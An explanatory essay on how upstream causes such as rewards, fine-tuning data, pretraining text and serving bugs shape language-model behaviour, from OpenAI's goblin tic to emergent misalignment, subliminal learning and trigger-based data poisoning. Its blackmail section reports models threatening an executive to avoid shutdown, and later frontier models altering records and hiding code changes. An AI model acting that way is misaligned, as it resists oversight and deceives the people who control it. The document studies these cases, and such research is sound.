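In November 2025, users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming at the time.

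A word can become more common without being a verbal tic. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the conversation needs. The paper proposes measuring both the share of responses that contain the expression and the share in which a reader judges it out of place. OpenAI's 175% figure doesn't separate out-of-place uses from relevant ones, so it may include answers to people who asked about goblins. When the investigators looked for other overused creatures, they found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

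Mentions jumped again with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators looked at "personalities", a setting that lets ChatGPT users choose a style. The personality called Nerdy came with a system prompt that told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy" mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the ratio between the two mention rates:

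(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) = 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78

Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses, assuming both percentages cover the same responses over the same period. If repeated mentions within a response were counted separately, the gap in the share of responses that mention goblins at all could be smaller.

The ratio of 78 also comes from observed conversations, not a controlled comparison. People who choose a nerdy assistant may play more fantasy games or write in ways that invite mentions of creatures, so part of the difference may come from them rather than from the prompt. Rerunning the same conversations with and without the prompt would remove that part.

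### Internet fashion alone

The simplest graph blames the text that the models learned from:

- internet text → weights → goblins

Ace Linguist's blog post *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) finds "gremlin" in its writer's own chats from November 2024, when the model was GPT-4o. It finds "goblin" from March 2025, months before GPT-5.1. The post suggests the social network Tumblr as the source, because its users often call themselves goblins and gremlins, and notes that OpenAI reportedly made a deal in 2024 to train on Tumblr's data. A commenter in the discussion thread *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* pointed instead to engineers, who have long spoken of "gremlins in the machine".

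OpenAI rejected fashion as the whole explanation because goblin mentions were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, not spread fairly evenly across ChatGPT. That concentration alone doesn't rule it out, because the fashion may be strongest in nerdy parts of the internet, and a prompt asking for a nerdy style could bring out that text. The timing is stronger evidence against the fashion explanation, since mentions rose while OpenAI was training on the Nerdy reward, presumably after the pretraining text had already had its effect.

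Going by this graph, the fix would be to remove creature talk from the pretraining data or wait for the fashion to pass, but neither would have changed the reward.

Internet text still belongs in the graph if the question is why the habit involved goblins and not, say, teapots. RL can only strengthen words that a model already produces now and then, and OpenAI's explanation begins with rewarded answers that happened to contain goblins. An explanation of why GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins so much more than GPT-5.2 can probably hold that text fixed.

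### The Nerdy prompt alone

The concentration in one personality suggests a graph with a cause close to the act:

- Nerdy prompt → context → goblins

On this view, mentions of goblins should be common wherever the prompt is present and no more common than before anywhere else. Their frequency should also stay the same from one model to the next unless someone rewrites the prompt. The obvious fix is to retire the prompt, which OpenAI did in mid-March 2026.

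Mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking then dropped. If the former Nerdy conversations had become like everyone else's, mentions would have fallen to 0.333 ÷ 0.975 = 34% of their earlier level. The drop is good evidence that the prompt was a cause, but it doesn't show that the prompt was the only one. If training had put the habit in the weights and the prompt merely brought it out, removing the prompt would also have made the habit rarer.

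The comparison between models is what breaks this graph. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the figures from OpenAI's chart:

| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell |

The Nerdy personality mentioned goblins 40 times as often as it had two versions earlier, but its prompt had not changed, so the prompt alone cannot explain the increase. Mentions also rose in three personalities that never used the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy responses excluded.

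### A reward acting through the weights

The investigators suspected that training the model to follow personality instructions was amplifying the habit. This adds a cause further upstream:

- Nerdy reward → weights
- weights, Nerdy prompt → goblins

OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written during RL, matching those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

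A reward that neither favours nor penalises mentions of creatures should come out positive in about half the datasets. OpenAI does not state how many datasets there were, but 21 is the smallest number that can give 76.2% (16 out of 21). If the datasets were independent, such a reward would do at least that well about once in 75 attempts. The investigators also examined more than one reward, and checking 20 rewards of this kind would give about a one-in-four chance of finding a result like this. This is less of a concern here because they already suspected personality training.

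Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences between tasks, but it does not show whether the reward favours the word "goblin" or a playful style. Playful answers may contain more goblins and also score higher for being playful. The investigators could test this without training anything, by replacing each goblin with an ordinary word and scoring the answer again. If the score stayed the same, the reward favoured playfulness, and the goblins were a side effect. Removing them from the training data might then lead to some other mannerism instead.

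The investigators tracked mentions during training, both with the Nerdy prompt and without it. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present. Training had therefore changed the weights, which both conditions share, and a graph containing only the prompt cannot represent that change. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from Nerdy training to everything else. This is the most likely explanation, but another reward that favoured playful writing could also have raised both rates. A second run without the Nerdy reward would have distinguished these explanations.

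The matching rise during training seems to conflict with the chart, where Nerdy rose by 3,881% and Default by only 64%. Goblins that came from users' own topics may explain part of the difference. Suppose they made up 59 of every 60 goblins in Default under GPT-5.2 and stayed constant, while the remaining one was a tic. A fortyfold rise in the tic would then raise Default's total by about 65%. This cannot explain why mentions fell in Efficient and Professional. Their prompts presumably held the habit down, so the size of the reward's effect depends on the prompt.

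The repair that follows from this graph is to remove the reward before training the next model.

### Model outputs as training data

OpenAI's last addition was a loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain creatures, so the model writes more of them. Some of the model's answers then become fine-tuning examples, and the habit grows stronger. Across two models, the graph is:

- Nerdy reward → weights of the first model → its answers → fine-tuning data → weights of the second model → goblins

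If this graph is right, goblins should turn up in the later model's fine-tuning data, and the habit can persist after both the prompt and the reward are removed. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

An outside experiment supports the loop more directly. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned small open models on answers that all mentioned a goblin, and varied the system prompt during training. One of their prompts was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. With that prompt in training, the models mentioned goblins far more often under it than under other prompts, by 61.9 percentage points. The researchers also trained in two stages, first with no system prompt and then with a persona. The table gives the share of answers that mention a goblin, averaged over three personas:

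| Fine-tuning on goblin answers | Tested with the persona's prompt | Tested with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the persona's prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with the persona's | 72.8% | 68.0% |

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a habit trained under a persona stayed almost entirely within that persona unless the model had already learned it in ordinary conversation. OpenAI's goblin habit might likewise have stayed within the Nerdy personality if no goblin answers had entered the general fine-tuning data. The comparison is loose, because Zhao and colleagues trained small models on fixed examples, whereas OpenAI used RL, which may spread a habit more readily. GPT-5.4 may also have inherited some of the habit from earlier models before its Nerdy training began.

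How much damage a loop does depends on how much of the habit each model passes on. Let m be the share of answers with a goblin tic, r the part that the reward adds in each generation, and g the fraction that the next model inherits:

m(next) = r + g × m

If g is below 1, the habit levels off at r ÷ (1 − g) and fades once the reward is gone. In the earlier invented example, with 1% added and 80% inherited, it would level off at 5%. If g is above 1, the habit grows even with no reward. Imitation alone should not push g above 1, since a model that learns to copy its data should reproduce roughly the frequencies in it. Zhao and colleagues' models did not reach even those frequencies. Every training example contained a goblin, but only 40% to 73% of the answers did. For g to exceed 1, something would have to favour goblin answers when the training data is selected, such as a grader that prefers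 them. The loop probably carried the habit from one model to the next, while the reward caused most of the increase.

The full graph supports removing the reward and cleaning the data. OpenAI did both, filtering out training examples that contained creature words, though such a filter catches only the words on its list.

Zhao and colleagues tested a repair that would let a developer keep a playful personality. During fine-tuning, they penalised the model for drifting from its original answers when it had no system prompt. They trained one small model, Qwen3-4B, on goblin answers with a generic assistant prompt. Under other prompts, it mentioned goblins in 39.4% of its answers without the penalty and 4.5% with it. The rate under the training prompt did not fall.

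### How strong the case is

OpenAI's investigators sampled the model during training with and without the Nerdy instructions, and the company later withdrew those instructions from ChatGPT. The withdrawal had no control group, so other changes in mid-March could have contributed to the drop.

The rest of the evidence for the graph is observational: the counts after each launch, the concentration in one personality, the scores of past answers, the fine-tuning data and the rise in GPT-5.5. OpenAI did intervene on training by removing the reward and filtering the data, but it made both changes together and gives no result for a model trained afterwards. It also reports no controlled retraining, so nobody outside the company has seen what GPT-5.4 would have been like without the Nerdy reward.

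The evidence that the reward was a cause is still good. The reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures, and while it was in use, mentions rose both where it applied and elsewhere. Each of these facts has another possible explanation, but no other single explanation accounts for all three as easily. The evidence was certainly enough to justify dropping a reward for a personality that the company had already retired.

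The case for the loop is weaker. The rise in GPT-5.5 rules out the Nerdy prompt as the only cause, but it does not separate the reward from the loop. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the source of the goblins, so the Nerdy reward may still have been shaping its weights directly. A fork experiment with four branches would settle how much each contributed:

| | Original fine-tuning data | Filtered fine-tuning data |
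|---|---|---|
| Nerdy reward kept | Both routes open | Reward only |
| Nerdy reward removed | Inherited data only | Neither |

If the branch with only the inherited data still produced many goblins, the loop would matter a great deal. If it produced almost none, removing the reward would have been enough. The experiment would be hard to justify for goblins, but the same design would suit a dangerous habit.

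An outside test shows that measuring the wrong outcome can easily hide a real cause. After users discovered that Codex's instructions forbade talk of goblins, Arena, a site that compares models, posted a plot of creature words in GPT models' answers on its own traffic. The instruction did not apply there. The post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* then tried to elicit goblins by asking each model short questions, ten times each. When asked to name a creature beginning with G, with no system prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, while GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times. When five models were asked an open question about fantasy and adventure, there were two goblins in 50 answers.

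The post treats this as evidence against training on human ratings as the cause of the habit, and leans towards coding personas as the trigger. But a habit that appears in 1% of answers will be absent from a set of ten about 90% of the time. The creatures had also been appearing in metaphors, and a request for the name of an animal leaves no room for one. The variable that OpenAI's graph explains is closer to "an unprompted goblin in a playful explanation".

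### Whether later models lost the habit

OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and the company added an instruction to the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction forbids talk of goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. PC Gamer calls this a band-aid that leaves the root cause alone. That is fair for GPT-5.5, but its weights already existed, so changing the old reward could no longer affect its behaviour. Without further training, OpenAI could change only the context. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone can compare how the same weights behave with and without it.

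Fixing the reward and the data could only help models trained later, and no goblin rate seems to be public for any model after GPT-5.5. Wu and colleagues reviewed evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest releases. They note that OpenAI's September description of how GPT-6 Sol and Luna write gives selected examples of better prose but no overall rate.

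ITHome's *OpenAI GPT-6 Sol 被破解，30 万字系统提示词已泄露*, a Chinese report on the leaked Codex instructions for GPT-6 Sol, describes a ban on stock words such as "delve" and "leverage" but mentions no ban on mentioning creatures. OpenAI may have dropped that ban because the goblin habit had gone, or the reporter may have left it out, since the leaked text runs to 294,000 characters.

Anyone with access to the models could test whether the repairs worked by giving GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and a newer model the same playful and technical requests, without the suppressing instruction, and counting the out-of-place creatures in their answers. A low count for the newer model would suggest that the repairs had worked, but it would not show whether the reward or the data had mattered more.

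## When causes far upstream explain most of the behaviour, and when they do not

OpenAI looked further upstream because the goblins had become more frequent while the Nerdy prompt stayed the same. Some investigators have traced behaviour to causes much further upstream than a reward, while others have traced faults to servers or stray instructions near deployment.

An upstream cause explains most of a behaviour if changing that cause affects how often the behaviour occurs more than any ordinary change to the prompt or the surrounding software would. This depends on which prompts count as ordinary, so the conclusion can differ between two questions about the same model.

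### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, all answered with insecure code that the users had not asked for and were not warned about. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. Some of its answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice, though the training data contained nothing of the kind. This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment.

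A second copy, trained on secure answers to the same requests, stayed well behaved. Both copies were tested on the same questions, so the difference in behaviour has to come from their weights, and their training sets differed only in the code.

The size of the measured effect depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% were misaligned on 48 questions that the team had registered in advance. The 6% is the better guide to how the model behaves in general.

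The effect is not limited to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced it by training models on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and the advice caused more misalignment than the code. They also trained o3-mini by RL with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned, even though a grader returns a single number, which carries far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training may have drawn on something already in the model. If so, part of the cause lies further upstream, in pretraining.

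Schreiber and Goldstein tested how general the effect is. They fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and on insecure code, using two random seeds, and had each model complete 240 sentence openings. One opening was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 ended the friendship after training on secure code and described an armed confrontation after training on insecure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, were reliably worse after insecure code with both seeds. Three others were worse with one seed. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern. It reports a fall in alignment in all four models tested, two from OpenAI and two Qwen models with more than 200 billion weights.

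Timing also matters. Training took about 40 steps, and on average a model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill by the last checkpoint before its misalignment became measurable. For these models, "training on insecure code" is therefore a less accurate description of the cause than "continuing to train on insecure code after the model had mostly learned to write it". However, Schreiber and Goldstein counted a checkpoint as safe if its decline in alignment was not statistically significant, so a small decline could have begun earlier. When they fine-tuned on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned, on average 39% of the way through learning the task, so stopping early did not help much.

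The same fine-tuning data can have a large effect on one model and none on another. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on the test prompts before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to those prompts would be afterwards. So a causal graph of emergent misalignment needs an arrow from the fine-tuning data and another from the model's weights before fine-tuning.

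### Traits that travel through unrelated data

In the goblin case, anyone searching the fine-tuning data could find the goblins. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a trait can also pass from one model to another through data that contains no sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a system prompt such as "You love owls" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", which started from the same base model, on those numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the student names owls when asked about animals and mentions them in answers to everyday questions.

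Their explanation depends on the shared starting point, and a simplified version takes two lines. Let δ be the small change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher, and let J describe how the model's outputs on some text respond to small changes in its weights. On that text, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about Jδ. A training step of size η that pulls the student's outputs towards the teacher's changes the student's weights by

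Δ = η JᵀJδ

and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

δ · Δ = η |Jδ|²

which is never negative. The student moves towards the teacher or not at all, whatever the text is about. If the student had started from other weights, nothing would guarantee this.

The explanation predicts little or no transfer between unrelated models, and Cloud's team found none between models with different starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this more thoroughly in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained thousands of small students on numbers from teachers that preferred a certain animal, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students became more likely to name the animal than every control, and how much the probability typically rose in those students.

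| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

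The effect can therefore occur without a shared base model, but sharing one makes it much larger, at least when the student learns from the teacher's text. When the student learned directly from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, a common method of training small models from large ones, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage.

Tang and colleagues also tested what carries the signal by replacing the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the frequencies the teacher used, which removes any pattern in their order. This kept 40–92% of the transfer in three Pythia models, so much of the signal there came from how often the teacher used each number. In OLMo models it kept only 5–36%.

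*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. But Tang and colleagues still got transfer when they trained all the weights. Their results come mostly from very small models and from preferences for animals, trees and colours. Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models also needed so much training that the student became worse at language.

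The teacher's system prompt is a proximate cause of the teacher's behaviour and an upstream cause of the student's, which complicates the causal graph. An investigator who read every one of the student's training examples would find nothing wrong with them. It is more useful to know which model wrote the examples and under what instructions.

### A few hundred documents

Upstream causes can also be deliberate. In data poisoning, an attacker adds documents to the training data to give the model a hidden behaviour, which often appears only after a certain phrase, called a trigger.

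In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which becomes impractical as training sets grow. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

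The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The trigger made the models write gibberish, and without it they wrote normally. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens the largest model was trained on. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples determined whether an 8-billion-weight Llama model would obey harmful requests after the trigger, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

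The graph should include the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data. It is unclear whether emergent misalignment works the same way. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples and found that misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the code. But they kept the total at 6,000 examples, so the number of bad examples rose with their share, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

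Whether the poison or the prompt explains the gibberish depends on what is being compared. The trigger fully explains why the model wrote gibberish in this answer and not in the last one, but the poisoned documents explain why this model breaks down at a phrase that other models ignore. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

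### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

One Anthropic safety test puts a model in charge of a fictional company's email. The model learns from the messages that an executive who is having an affair is about to shut it down. Models from several developers threatened to reveal the affair, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes three explanations that Anthropic considered for the model's blackmail. In two of them, the cause was post-training, the stages after pretraining. Rewards meant to make the model helpful and harmless might have encouraged blackmail by accident, or the habit might have spread from training on other skills. The third was that the behaviour came from pretraining and post-training had failed to override it. Almost all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models was ordinary chat, with no examples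 of an agent using tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model might have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as the AI in that story would.

Anthropic now thinks the third explanation is largely right, and has several pieces of evidence:

- In a test involving sabotage of cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude. The safety training had apparently attached to the character with that name.
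- The company put a smaller model through a reduced version of post-training. Misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off early. If the rewards had been encouraging it, the rate should have risen.
- Researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about well-behaved AI systems. None of the stories targeted blackmail, but misbehaviour in the tests dropped.

They also tried several kinds of added training. The first three rows show averages over three tests (blackmail, sabotage and framing somebody for a crime), and the last shows only the blackmail rate, from a separate experiment.

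| Added training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples, in which the AI also explains its values | 22% | 3% |
| The same approach with nearly three times as much text | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about Claude's principles, with stories about admirable AI systems | 65% | 19% |

A dataset of 3 million tokens did as well as the largest of these, which had about 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test. In the smaller dataset, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice.

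The evidence against the first explanation is good, but the evidence against the second is weaker. The reduced post-training run and the later runs that checked whether the improvements lasted all concentrated on safety data, so we can't tell from them what large amounts of RL on coding or other skills would do. Training on admirable stories can reduce blackmail, but this does not prove that sinister stories had caused it. The experiment by Tice and colleagues comes closer to a direct test because it changed the pretraining text itself.

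In this account, pretraining and the gap in safety training also combine to cause the blackmail, so removing the sinister stories or filling the gap should make it rarer. Anthropic's new training in effect does some of both. The prompt matters too, since removing one instruction made Opus 4.1 resort to blackmail far less often. But the wording of the test can't explain why newer models behave differently in the same scenario.

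Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail, down from 96%. This slightly overstates the improvement, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Later models' pretraining data may also have included descriptions of the test. The researchers avoided this problem in their own experiments by using models that predate the test's publication.

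### Photographs with rulers in them

An upstream cause can also be a pattern in how people collected the data. The auditing method G-AUDIT searches medical datasets for such patterns before anyone relies on a model trained on them. For each attribute of the data, such as the clinic or the camera, it measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis and how easily a model could detect the attribute. A model is more likely to use an attribute as a shortcut if it scores high on both.

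ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* describes a dataset of skin photographs from two clinics. One mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer, and the other was a general practice with far fewer cases. The clinics used different cameras, and one regularly placed rulers in its photographs. A model could therefore learn to associate image quality or a ruler with cancer.

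Suppose, with invented numbers, that each clinic supplied 1,000 photographs, and that 40% of the first clinic's and 5% of the second's showed cancer. A model that only recognised the first clinic's camera, and labelled every photograph from it as cancer, would catch 400 of the 450 cancers (89%) and wrongly flag 600 of the 1,550 healthy patients (39%). These results might be mistaken for mediocre but real diagnostic skill. At a third clinic that used the same camera as the first but had few cancers, the model would flag every patient.

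The clinic is a common cause of the camera, the rulers and the number of cancers in the data, just as the training mazes tied the floor to the pill for Déletang and colleagues' agent A. An audit of the data can show that a shortcut is available, but not whether a given model uses it. An analyst can test that by adding a ruler to a photograph, or removing one, and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. If it does, cropping out the rulers would be a natural fix, though the model could still use the camera. Collecting data in which both clinics have similar rates of cancer would remove the correlation that makes both shortcuts useful.

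### Two faults that began near deployment

In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to the software around the model and said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to Wccftech's *Grok meltdown*. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update went live late on 7 July and accidentally brought back old instructions about how Grok should interpret users' posts. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot and then removed the old code.

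xAI had offered a similar explanation in May, when Grok kept raising false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the company blamed that episode on an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

Musk gave a different account on 12 July. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces a post in which he said he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but found "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

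Both accounts can be right if they answer different questions. The instructions best explain why Grok changed on 7 July, since the company reports no change to the model at that moment. They don't explain why the model responded to them by praising Hitler. Dubiński and colleagues tested a prompt that told models to speak bluntly, not to fear offending the politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post they were answering. GPT-4.1 showed no sign of misalignment under this prompt, but a version they had fine-tuned on insecure code, with a training prompt meant to prevent wider harm, gave misaligned answers at an especially high rate. The effect of such an instruction depends heavily on the model's weights. Giving Grok's old instructions to several other models would show how much of the behaviour the instructions explain on their own.

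The second case has a cause even closer to the output. In August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the model:

- From 5 August, some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of its requests at first. A routine change to how the company spread its traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
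- From 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so that Thai characters might appear in an English answer.
- Also in late August, new code for choosing tokens exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that prepares other programs to run on a chip. The software sometimes dropped the most probable token altogether.

The fault did not involve the weights or the prompt. The argument that weights and context screen off training history assumes that the computer carries out the model's calculation correctly, and here it did not. An analyst who compared two answers to one prompt and attributed the difference to random sampling would have missed the fault, because it could also affect one request and not the next.

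A workaround also hid the compiler fault, much as a backup gene can hide the effect of disabling another. Engineers had added the workaround in December 2024 for a related problem, and it happened to mask the deeper fault. They removed it when they thought they had fixed the original problem, and the deeper fault appeared, although its cause had been present for months.

### Four signs of an upstream cause

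These cases suggest four signs that a cause lies upstream, though none is reliable alone: the behaviour persists across prompts, appears in sibling models, changes when training changes, and remains after a local repair. A local repair is a patch aimed at the symptom, such as a new line in the prompt, a filter, or a little extra training on the failing cases.

| Case | Persists across prompts | Appears in sibling models | Survives local repair | Changes with training |
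|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Yes | In some, mostly the largest | In part | Yes |
| Number sequences | Yes | Most strongly with a shared base | Yes, filtering the text did not stop it | Yes |
| Poisoned documents | No, needs the trigger | Yes, in every size that got 250 documents | Fades slowly | Yes |
| Blackmail | Depends on the instructions and the AI's name | Yes, across several developers | Yes, as other misconduct | Yes |
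| Grok | Across many posts | Not known | The name came back | Not known |
| Claude's bugs | Yes | Yes, in at least four models | No | Nobody changed the training |

Persistence across prompts correctly pointed Betley's team to training, but it would mislead an investigator about Claude's bugs, which affected unrelated requests because they acted after the model had processed the prompt. For some users the bugs looked even more persistent, since a conversation that had reached the wrong server tended to stay there. An investigator can check for this by running the same weights on another platform. The two bugs that corrupted the choice of tokens did not affect Claude on Amazon's or Google's platforms, a difference that training could not explain. A system prompt also accompanies every request, so varying only the user's words does not rule it out as a cause.

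The sign can also fail in the other direction, because training can install a behaviour that appears only with a cue. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3% of the time when asked how to make one in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when asked about boredom on a fishing trip. An investigator who noticed only that the misaligned answers came from questions about the sea might blame the questions rather than the training. If nobody tries the right prompt, the upstream cause can go completely unnoticed. Looking inside the model may help. Wang and colleagues found that a feature linked to toxic characters became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored zero on their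 tests for misaligned answers.

Finding the same behaviour in sibling models helps identify its cause only if the analyst knows what the models share. Claude's bugs affected Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5 because these models ran on the same kind of servers. Blackmail appeared in models from several developers, which is consistent with their all having trained on stories about dangerous AI, but the models were also given the same test. Changing the AI's name in the prompt was a better experiment because it held the model and the scenario fixed. The absence of a behaviour from sibling models proves little about its cause. Ten of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models did not reliably show the effect, but the insecure code still caused it in the two that did.

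The most informative sign in the blackmail case was that misbehaviour persisted after a local repair. After Sonnet 4.5 was trained to resist scenarios like the test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training. In later simulations, Anthropic found frontier models altering records, hiding a change to some code and coaching a human who stood in for somebody else. When a repair removes one symptom but leaves related ones, this suggests that they share a cause, although these newer failures may have causes of their own.

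A behaviour can persist after a prompt change without coming from the weights. Days after xAI had removed the old instructions from Grok's prompt, a newer model, Grok 4, was still calling itself MechaHitler. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduces, users had asked the model for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web and found the meme that its predecessor had started. On this account, the behaviour persisted through search results rather than the weights, and xAI responded by changing the prompt.

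The opposite mistake is to treat a successful patch as proof that the cause was close to the behaviour. For example, OpenAI's instruction to avoid goblins suppressed a habit that training had produced.

**Change with training** is the strongest of the four because it involves intervening on the suspected cause, but the kind of change matters. After making GPT-4o misaligned by training it on insecure code, Wang and colleagues trained it on 120 examples of secure code, and its misaligned answers almost disappeared. The same amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, although a lack of health advice is not a plausible cause of the misalignment. Extra training that removes a behaviour shows that training can control it, but to find the cause, researchers need to leave out the suspected data, train again and compare the results. Betley, Souly and Cloud's teams all used controls of this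 kind.

The repair may also be less complete than it looks. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation. The misalignment then seemed to be gone on ordinary questions. But when a system prompt asked for answers in the format of a Python string, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

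## How far to follow design and management decisions

People's decisions contribute to training sets and server faults, such as how to score a task or whether to keep a system running after an alarm. An analyst who keeps asking why will reach those decisions, and then the budgets, competitors and laws that shaped them. Industrial accident investigators have argued for decades about how far back to trace causes.

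### Where investigators stop

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen noticed that investigators rarely explain why they stop where they do. He described the stop rule they seem to follow, which is to trace events backwards until they reach a familiar cause with a known cure. The stopping point also depends on their purpose. Someone assigning blame stops at a person who could have acted differently, while someone improving a plant stops at a fault they know how to fix.

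The leak at Bhopal, India, shows how choosing where to stop an investigation can go wrong. In December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a Union Carbide plant and toxic gas escaped. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson discusses the case in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). An investigator could stop at the worker who washed the pipes without checking for a safety disk, at the maintenance sheet that did not mention the disk, or at the cost-cutting that had removed the shift supervisor.

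Leveson thinks arguing over these stopping points misses the larger problem. The plant had switched off a refrigeration unit to save money, then raised the temperature alarm from 11 °C to 20 °C to suit the warmer tank. It had also halved its operating and maintenance staff. Auditors had reported many of the faults two years earlier, and a similar leak had happened the year before. Inserting the disk would have prevented that night's leak, but she argues that something else would have set off an accident.

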